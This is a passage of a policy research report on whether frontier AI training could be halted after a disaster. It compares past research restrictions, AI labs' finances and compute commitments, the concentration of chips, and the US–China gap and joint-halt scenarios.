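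The government had never before made grants for this research, so the policy was less of a cut than its critics implied. But the NIH had invited proposals in 2000, and many scientists had expected more generous terms. Most of the approved lines were also contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for medicine. A laboratory that used both federal money and new lines had to keep two sets of rooms and equipment. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage, of the Salk Institute, saying, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

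In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured how far American research fell behind. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for scientists in the United States and elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 and was just as exciting, but no policy restricted it.

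In simplified form, their estimate is

effect = (US ÷ foreign citations, stem cells) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations, RNA interference),

with each part measured against its level before 2001. A result of 1 means no effect, and 0.41 means that American output was 59% lower than the comparison field would predict. The model also allows for the age of each paper and for the fact that some papers attract more citations than others.

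American output was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Furman and colleagues estimate the shortfall over the whole period at 35% to 40%. Output recovered while the restriction was still in force, so the recovery did not depend on the government lifting it.

Other funding made much of this recovery possible. Output from the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State funding came too late to start the rebound, because New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005.

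The timing is a problem for the estimate, because output had already dropped by about 51% in 2001, although the announcement came in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers, and the new administration had indeed put grant applications on hold. Compared with other stem cell research, American output clearly declined only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryos to mouse or adult cells, but scientists who switched would still be doing stem cell research.

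*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on total American output. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists had a 34% share, the same as in RNA interference and higher than in other stem cell research. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found an early lag and a later recovery. The 2015 study counted only 42 papers in the first five years, so most of its total comes from the years after the recovery.

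State money mattered more in this longer period. American states provided $250 million in 2007, and research grew in states that funded it early and declined in states that never did. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author. The policy had targeted research that created new cell lines, and that research fell, but it made up less than a tenth of the field.

Countries with stricter rules fell much further behind. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, France and Japan, where law or prevailing norms constrained the research. Scientists there produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Countries with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, gained share. A refusal to fund the work held American researchers back for a few years, whereas tighter restrictions seem to have kept research in these ten countries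 low throughout the decade. The work moved to places that allowed it, which made the worldwide loss smaller than the loss to any one country.

### What made the research stoppable

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not all of them in each.

| Condition | Solar geoengineering | Recombinant DNA | Embryonic stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single main funder | For SPICE, but not SCoPEx | Yes, the NIH for US universities | Only until donors and states stepped in |
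| A small profession with shared norms | Yes | Yes | Small, but many members opposed the limits |
| A visible test site | Yes | In Cambridge | No |
| Weak commercial demand | Yes, until recently | Yes, in 1974 | Mostly |

A single funder can stop a project without a law. The British research council did this with SPICE, and the US government did it when it paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. A funder has less of this power once someone else is willing to pay. American stem cell researchers needed only modest sums from other funders, since the federal government spent about $24 million on their field in 2005.

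Shared norms stop research fastest and most widely. Berg's letter stopped experiments in countries where the US government had no authority, and the taboo on geoengineering papers needed no enforcement. But norms work only if scientists agree with them. Most stem cell researchers thought the federal limits were wrong, and the best-connected found ways around them.

A test site gives outsiders something to object to, and often someone local has the power to refuse it. The Saami Council had no control over Harvard's budget, but it could object to the launch site Harvard needed. Computer models of the same particles attracted far less protest, even though they served the same purpose.

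When demand for a technology is weak, few powerful people lose anything if research on it stops. No company was waiting to sell the results of SPICE or SCoPEx, and in 1974 the biotechnology industry barely existed. Demand may also explain why restrictions fade. Genentech's success gave the United States a reason to relax its rules on recombinant DNA, and investors in solar geoengineering start-ups now have a reason to push for outdoor tests.

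Frontier AI training meets few of these conditions. Several companies pay for it, so no single funder can end it, although each still needs customers, investors or a rich parent company. The group of top researchers is fairly small, but they work for rival companies and share no norm against large training runs. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work in a field with so much existing research and so many careers invested in it. Outsiders can see the data centres but not the training inside them. The biggest difference is commercial demand, which is strong for AI and was weak in all three cases. Harrison adds that universities, which ran both cancelled balloon projects, are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies with large sums at stake. A disaster could change the norms and the demand, perhaps quickly. If it did, labs would find lost funding harder to replace than stem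 cell researchers did, because a single training run like Grok 4's costs about 20 times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005.

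## Who would pay for training if products were withdrawn

Frontier training is comparable in cost to prototype reactors, but it is as hard for outsiders to observe as bench research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. That is roughly twice what the US government spent on breeder reactors in 1979, adjusted for inflation.

Dependence on expected sales matters more here than cost or visibility, because it determines whether funding would stop. A lab trains a frontier model largely to sell it, much as a reactor company builds a prototype to win orders. But a model brings in revenue sooner and goes out of date faster. A one-year ban could use up most of a model's commercial life, while it might hardly affect a company that hoped to sell reactors ten years later and believed the ban would end.

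Chips are also easier to reuse than a half-built reactor, so a frontier training run is easier to postpone than a prototype reactor. A lab that gives up a run can use the same chips for experiments, a later model or answering customers' requests. Once the lab has promised to pay for the chips, cancelling the run saves little money.

### What the labs earn and what they owe

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, judging by its recent sales, and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.5 times since the start of the year.

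Anthropic's finances are the better documented of the two because it published a prospectus in October, before selling shares to the public. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue (Parekh 2026, *AI*). By the second quarter of 2026 that had fallen to 48 cents, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its only one in the six quarters it reported. Computing costs then rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). They came to nearly $10 billion in those three months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, by Josh You's count in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

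OpenAI has relied more on outside money. Leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* show 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so sales covered about 38% of costs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Anthropic has a large reserve. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, though *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower figure of $122 billion. Its November listing raised about $81.3 billion more, according to a note Patience published that day.

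Anthropic's spending commitments are larger still, at more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. The company expects to incur about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, by value, of a group of computing contracts worth $630 billion. Its customers have committed to much less. Most pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract, so a product ban would cut Anthropic's income almost at once, while most of its bills would still be due.

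Labs seldom publish how they divide their compute. According to press reports that Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research computing that it spread over several years. By 2025 inference had grown to about half of the total. If final training runs took about a tenth of the research half, as in 2024, they used about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models used about 45%.

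### The companies behind the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from larger companies. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together the four planned to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

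These four companies' commitments to future spending are even larger. By late October, they and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it overstates what the companies will spend on AI in the next few years. But the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

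*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. If a disaster led to a ban on AI sales, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose Anthropic's payments for computing and their own AI revenue while their stakes in Anthropic fell in value, so a lab could not count on its richest backers to make up for lost sales.

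Observers disagree about how nervous lenders already are. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes lenders as increasingly fearful and exasperated. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

Both could be right, because strong and weak borrowers face very different terms. Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion without apparent difficulty. But unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yield around 15%, and Patience reports that a contract of up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on money that nobody has yet raised. After a disaster, these smaller suppliers would probably run short of money first. The labs would then lose data centres they had expected to use in a year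 or two, even if they still had cash.

### Why investors pay in steps

Epoch AI argues that investors will not pay for a very large increase in compute all at once. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the lab earns from the products it releases, and then decide whether to pay for the next.

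Each step up in spending takes longer than the one before. A lab with less than $30 million to spend can rent chips almost immediately. At around $3 billion it needs a new data centre. At $10 billion to $30 billion it may also need a power station, which takes two to three years, and chipmakers may have to spend about two years expanding existing factories. At $300 billion chipmakers would have to build new factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing its product.

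When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment, and its stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected these delays together to push that back to around 2035.

Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in this argument. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model before its release. Builders might work faster, or a government might pay for a huge project in advance. The extra wait might also be only half as long as estimated.

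The figures for 2026 don't yet show the predicted slowdown. OpenAI is roughly tripling its computing budget this year, and Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. But the order of events fits the argument well. Labs released products, their revenue grew much faster than most companies' ever does, and investors then paid for a larger increase in computing.

Some of the new contracts could also end early. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027.

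A product ban would deprive investors of income and of a way to learn whether customers would pay for a new model. They could still look at benchmark scores, but they would have to fund the next, more expensive model with less evidence of demand than they had for the last one.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a lab has revenue of 40 a year and new capital of 60, and it spends half of the total, or 50, on training, including experiments. These proportions are close to OpenAI's in 2025.

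If a product ban after a disaster cuts a lab's revenue from 40 to 10, and investors put in 30 instead of 60, the lab's funding falls from 100 to 40. If the lab still spends half on training, training spending falls from 50 to 20, or by 60%. The drop in investment accounts for half of this loss, because training would have received 35 if investors had still put in 60.

The largest training run need not shrink as much as the budget. Suppose the final run before the ban cost 5, a tenth of the training budget, and used 5 units of computation, and that each unit of money buys 1.4 times as much computation every year as chips get better and cheaper. The table compares the cost of keeping the final run on the old trend of fivefold growth with the largest run a training budget of 20 could buy.

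| Year of the ban | Final run on the old trend | Cost of that run | Most that a budget of 20 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 18 | 28 |
| 2 | 125 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 | 625 | 228 | 55 |

In the first year, the lab could keep its final run on trend, with 2 left over for everything else, but it would have to give up almost all of its experiments and use methods it had barely tested. Its whole training budget would buy less than a third of the computation it needed in the second year and about 9% in the third.

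Epoch AI expects labs to make a smaller shift of this kind even without a disaster. When growth in their total compute slows, they could keep their largest training runs growing fivefold for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of that compute. A lab that had done this before a disaster would have less compute left to move to training afterward.

In the invented example, staying on trend also requires a rising budget. Even without a ban, a constant training budget of 50 would buy only 98 units in the second year, when the trend requires 125. A ban would therefore push training below trend even if it only stopped spending from growing.

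### Chips that stop serving customers

In the first months of a ban, a lab might have more compute for training than before. Suppose it splits its chips evenly between inference and research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the ban cuts customers' use by three quarters, in line with the fall in revenue in the example. The lab can then move three eighths of all its chips to research, which raises its research compute by 75%, or about four months' growth at the old rate.

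Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. About 870,000 of them would have been used for research, and the ban would have freed about 650,000 more.

The effect on a single final run could be even larger. If final runs use about 5% of a lab's compute and the ban frees another 37.5%, the lab could in theory make its next run more than eight times as large as the last, compared with fivefold growth under the old trend. But the lab could do this only once, because a year later it would have no more chips to move from serving customers.

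Some of the freed chips would not suit a single training run, because pretraining works best on chips that sit close together with fast connections, while a lab can answer requests from many smaller sites. Reinforcement learning would suit them better, because much of it consists of the model producing answers, which these chips were already doing. Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to several makes of chip at different cloud companies.

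Withdrawing products would make chips available for training only if customers used less computing overall. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude had their work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous 30 days. If a ban covered only some products, customers of the remaining ones could use the spare chips. If all products stopped, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips under contracts it cannot cancel, which would encourage it to do more training.

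### Three months or three years

A three-month ban would do little lasting harm to the invented lab. If money came in at the reduced rate for three months and at the old rate for the other nine, training would receive 42.5 instead of 50, or 15% less. The extra chips would raise research compute by an average of 19% over the same year. These effects would roughly cancel, and training might run slightly ahead of trend during the ban.

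The same seems to hold for a real company, Anthropic. The cash it held in June and the proceeds of its listing come to about $213 billion. Patience puts its computing bill for the next twelve months at $70 billion, or $17.5 billion a quarter, and its other costs were about $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If it lost all its revenue for three months, it would use up about a tenth of that $213 billion.

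In a three-year ban, by contrast, Anthropic would run out of money at about the end of the second year if it had no revenue and raised no new capital. The first year would cost around $90 billion, and the remaining commitments up to the end of 2030 average almost $120 billion a year. Anthropic would surely cancel what it could before the money ran out, and it would keep some revenue unless the ban covered everything. But cancelling contracts would also reduce the compute available for training.

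The length of the ban would affect which contracts a lab cancelled. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If a ban lasted three months, the market would reopen at about the time the notice expired, so Anthropic would have little reason to give up the chips. Cancelling would be one of the fastest ways to save money if the ban lasted three years.

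Nobody would know at the start how long the ban would last. The European suspension of GM crop approvals officially lasted about five years but kept the market closed for more than twenty. Investors who feared the same for AI might withdraw during the first three months, and a ban that governments meant to be short could then have some of the effects of a long one. A fixed end date would help only if investors believed that governments would keep to it.

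### Money that does not depend on selling models

Internal use gives a lab a reason to keep training when it cannot sell the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating in November whether to keep future models for internal use.

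But using a model internally doesn't bring in revenue. A lab might sell discoveries or software that an unreleased model had produced, if the ban allowed it, but those sales would take time to match the tens of billions of dollars in existing sales. Otherwise, investors would have to fund training now for an advantage that might earn money only once the market reopened.

Internal use also takes chips away from training. The Rundown AI reports an OpenAI estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored, though this varies widely by task. After a disaster, regulators and insurers would probably demand more monitoring, so the chips freed by withdrawing products would not all go to larger training runs.

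Military and other state buyers could replace commercial customers altogether, as the US Navy did for reactor designers after Three Mile Island. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, and OpenAI has committed $50 billion for 2026. Keeping both at that level would cost a government about $90 billion a year, more than ten times what the United States spent on nuclear research at its 1979 peak.

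A government that wanted to fund only research, at only one lab, might need $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States or China could afford this if its leaders thought the technology vital. But that sum would only keep the lab's research compute at its current level. To match the recent growth of the labs' computing budgets, the government would have to triple or quadruple its spending within a year, and then do so again. China's GM crop programme was much easier to sustain, with a total budget of about $3.8 billion over more than a decade.

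Parent companies are the most plausible source of steady money. The table shows how much compute each of the five largest frontier developers used at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and what could pay for it if AI sales stopped.

| Lab | Compute in H100 equivalents | Money from outside AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Alphabet's other businesses |
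| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cash reserves and investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta's advertising |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX's other businesses and investors |

The order of the first two is uncertain, because the estimate for Google DeepMind could be wrong by half a million chips or more in either direction. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI doubts that their frontier labs use even half of it. Cloud customers and the companies' other products use the rest. If demand from those customers fell after a disaster, either company could give its own lab many more chips without buying any.

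SpaceX could do the same. If Anthropic ended its rental agreements, SpaceX would lose a customer worth billions of dollars a month but get the chips back for its own lab.

It is less certain that the parent companies would want to keep paying for training. Their advertising and other profits would survive a ban on chatbots, but Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in. Shareholders who accepted this because they expected AI revenue might demand cuts once that revenue disappeared. A parent could satisfy them by cancelling new data centres while its lab went on training with the chips it had. Training compute would then grow more slowly as the lab ran out of spare chips.

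The view that withdrawing products would cut off money for training therefore fits independent labs better than those with rich parent companies. The compute trend follows the largest training run in the world, so one well-funded lab could keep it going for a while after the others had fallen behind.

### Would training catch up after a ban?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expects a lab that resumes larger training runs after a halt to only partly catch up to where it would have been without the halt. Labs learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also makes further progress easier, because better models bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and user data, and can help speed up the lab's own research.

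A ban on products alone would still let labs learn from training, but they would lose revenue and user data immediately, and investment and staff more gradually.

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up after falling behind their earlier trend. In his research for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger found only one example, the land speed record, and even that did not quite return to its old trend.

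Optical cables looked more like a full return to trend. Their capacity stopped growing for a time, then rose quickly back to its old path. Growth had paused because the next generation of cables needed three improvements to work together. No ban or loss of money had held them back, so they offer little evidence about how a banned technology would recover.

Heninger also looked at alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became much more efficient during those years, so producers might have been able to make alcohol far more cheaply once it was legal again. He found no price data that could settle the question, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

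Heninger notes that advocates of nuclear power hope lighter regulation would bring construction costs back down to their 1960s level. Even they do not claim that costs would fall to what they would be now if the 1960s trend had continued.

American research on embryonic stem cells came closer to a real recovery, with yearly output back to roughly the expected level by 2007. But scientists only had to publish at a normal rate again, without making up for the papers they had not written. Training compute would have to reach a target that had kept rising fivefold every year.

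That might be possible after a short ban. Chips the labs had already ordered would keep arriving, and most suppliers would still be in business. Local moratoria on data centres could hinder it, but a shortage of money probably would not.

After three years, the gap would be much harder to close. The invented lab's final run would use at most 55 units, compared with 625 on the old trend. To return to the trend three years later, the lab would have to increase its training compute about elevenfold every year, more than twice the old rate. It would also need new data centres and probably new chip factories, and would have to persuade investors to pay for them before it had sold anything.

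## Whether a few labs and foreign rivals make training easier or harder to stop

A shortage of money would slow training over months or years. A government could stop training in days if its order reached every company able to train a frontier model and it was willing to let foreign rivals continue. Both conditions depend on which companies and countries have the chips.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. This assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If installation takes six months, the total was closer to 12 million. The table divides Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers by each total.

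| Lab | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 38% | 51% |

These shares cover research, training and inference together. Frontier training is probably more concentrated, because many of the remaining chips are used to recommend videos, run smaller models or work on other problems such as robotics. Ownership is also more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

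The gap between countries is wider than the gap between labs. The United States received 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Yam News report on the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many are less powerful, partly because of US export controls.

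A tenth of 16 million is 1.6 million, so all AI developers in China combined may have had about as much computing power at the end of 2025 as OpenAI alone. Smuggled chips would raise the Chinese figure, and Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

### Few companies, large sites and one supply chain

Orders to five American companies would cover most frontier training outside China. If a lab resisted, the government could turn to the companies that rent it computing power, any of which could cut it off. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic.

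The legal basis for such an order is unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists as an open question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what powers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as Lawfare reported, but it did not stop the company from training new ones.

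Some of the sites are easy to find. At the end of 2025, two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, nearly 90% of the computing power SpaceXAI used. One Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 for Anthropic, around two-fifths of its total. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Google DeepMind's computing would be harder to isolate, because it shares Google's chips with cloud customers and Google's other products.

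The supply of new chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print their finest patterns. Nvidia is the easiest of the three to bypass, since Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. TSMC is much harder to replace. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, in one of the last steps of manufacturing.

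But cutting off new chips would work slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. When sales grow at that rate for long enough, chips less than a year old provide about 60% of the computing power in use. A one-year embargo would therefore leave the world with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

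Labs could make up for some of that by using their existing chips differently. If final training runs take about 5% of a lab's compute, as OpenAI's probably did in 2025, raising their share to half would allow a run ten times larger. Tenfold growth would take about 17 months at the old rate, though the lab would have to give up most of its experiments and many of its customers. An embargo would slow the growth of training compute within a year or two, but would not stop a run already under way.

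### Why so few companies may be hard to stop

The five labs and their suppliers have become a large part of the American economy, while solar geoengineering had no industry of that size to protect it. Epoch AI expected world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. A government that halted frontier training after a disaster would put much of that spending at risk when the economy might already be in trouble.

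Concentration also helps labs train out of public view. The public usually learns of a model when its developer releases it, and after a backlash a lab might release nothing for a long time. Protesters could then object to its data centres but would have no product to object to. A government could demand more information, but it would depend heavily on what the companies told it, at least until it had its own inspectors.

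A government might also protect the labs. Barnett and Scher describe a US National Project, in which the US government first helps secure the labs against spies, then helps lead AI development and races China to build systems far more capable than people. An AI disaster could lead officials to choose this path if they concluded that frontier training was too dangerous for private companies but too valuable to give up. Public money, rather than product revenue, would then pay for training, as it paid for naval reactors.

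Under a national project, one authority would control most of the world's frontier training and could end it without a new law. Barnett and Scher mention the possibility that the leaders of such a project would recognise the danger and quickly switch to seeking a halt. But those leaders would have been given their budget to beat China, and would find it hard to tell their government that the attempt was too dangerous.

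AI compute is likely to become more concentrated. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. An order to two companies would then cover most of the world's AI compute, but more of the economy would depend on them.

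### How far behind China is

If American labs stopped training, the effect on the world's strongest models would depend on how soon someone else caught up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability.

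On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on November 4. It will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so its size depends heavily on when it is measured.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

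These figures all compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a country can lead the world and still publish weaker open models than its rival. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lead is larger than three months.

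The gap in computing power is larger. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If the largest training runs differ by the same factor and training compute grows fivefold a year, China is about 14 months behind. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes the Chinese lab Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources", so Chinese labs seem to get more from each chip or to concentrate their chips on fewer projects.

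Barnett and Scher think a pause in the United States alone might be enough for a short time if the American lead were large. American officials could use the lead to negotiate a joint halt, and stopping first would be a sacrifice, so it would be a believable sign that they took the danger seriously. By Raschka's figure, though, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up almost half the lead. MIRI expects the infrastructure for a joint halt to take years to build, so the lead could easily run out before the agreement was ready.

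### Would China slow down too?

China might not keep its current pace if the United States stopped, because its developers depend on American companies in several ways. Most obviously, Chinese labs use American-designed chips, some bought legally and others smuggled. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

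How an American halt would affect this supply depends on export controls. The United States takes more than three-quarters of new AI compute, so if its labs stopped buying, chipmakers would cut production or look for other customers. Chinese labs would gain little if the US government kept its controls, but if it relaxed them to keep Nvidia and its suppliers in business, an American halt could speed up training in China.

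Chinese labs may also depend on American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This is cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. If distillation explained most Chinese progress, a halt in America would soon leave Chinese labs with nothing new to copy. Interconnects argues that it explains little, and that it contributed to Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model that ranked third on one major index, to "a relatively small degree" at most. It credits Moonshot's success to doing the ordinary work on data, algorithms and tools well.

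That judgement rests mainly on how well Kimi K3 performs, which is indirect evidence, since a good copy would also score well. It also leaves open whether Chinese companies depend on others to show which approaches work. Knowing this can save a company years, even if it does all its own engineering. Interconnects praises the Chinese company DeepSeek for moving very quickly to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI had released the first well-known such model a few months earlier.

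This fits Jeffrey Heninger's argument that innovation is harder to relocate than the copying of finished technology. But he was thinking of industries in which one cluster leads by a wide margin. Moonshot and Z.ai are a few months behind the American labs, and they already have the staff and methods to train large models. Without American work to follow, they would probably progress more slowly but would be unlikely to stop.

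A product ban in the United States could even help Chinese AI companies. Customers who lost access to Claude or ChatGPT could run a downloaded Chinese model instead, and some would pay Chinese companies for support or hosting. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban could not have removed the copies already on people's computers.

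### What China has said about losing control of AI

Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which includes training, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Such standards could in principle restrict training runs as well as products, but the agency did not promise a limit on training compute.

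Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

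The essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies show no sign of waiting. The same post reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea.

Beijing has also called some foreign warnings "fearmongering" and seen calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Yet The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. A government can believe that AI may escape control and still suspect that a rival proposing a halt wants to protect its lead.

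President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's account, as jacquesthibs notes, is brief and adds little. Neither government announced a limit on training, but they now have an agreement of some kind to build on after a disaster.

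### What a joint halt on training would require

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. They prefer the last one in the table, in which countries build an "Off Switch" (the laws, institutions and monitoring needed for a halt) and then use it. They do not forecast training compute, so the last column is inferred from their descriptions.

| Scenario | Who controls training | Likely effect on training compute |
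|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Private companies, much as now | Grows as long as investors pay |
| US National Project | The US government | Continues, perhaps faster |
| Threat of Sabotage | Each country, under threat of attack by its rivals | Slows if the threats are believable |
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments acting together | Stops above an agreed limit |

In the sabotage scenario, countries might hold back without a treaty because they expect rivals to attack any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would remain stable. It works only if each side can see the other's projects and damage them in time, which is easier while training needs many thousands of chips in one place.

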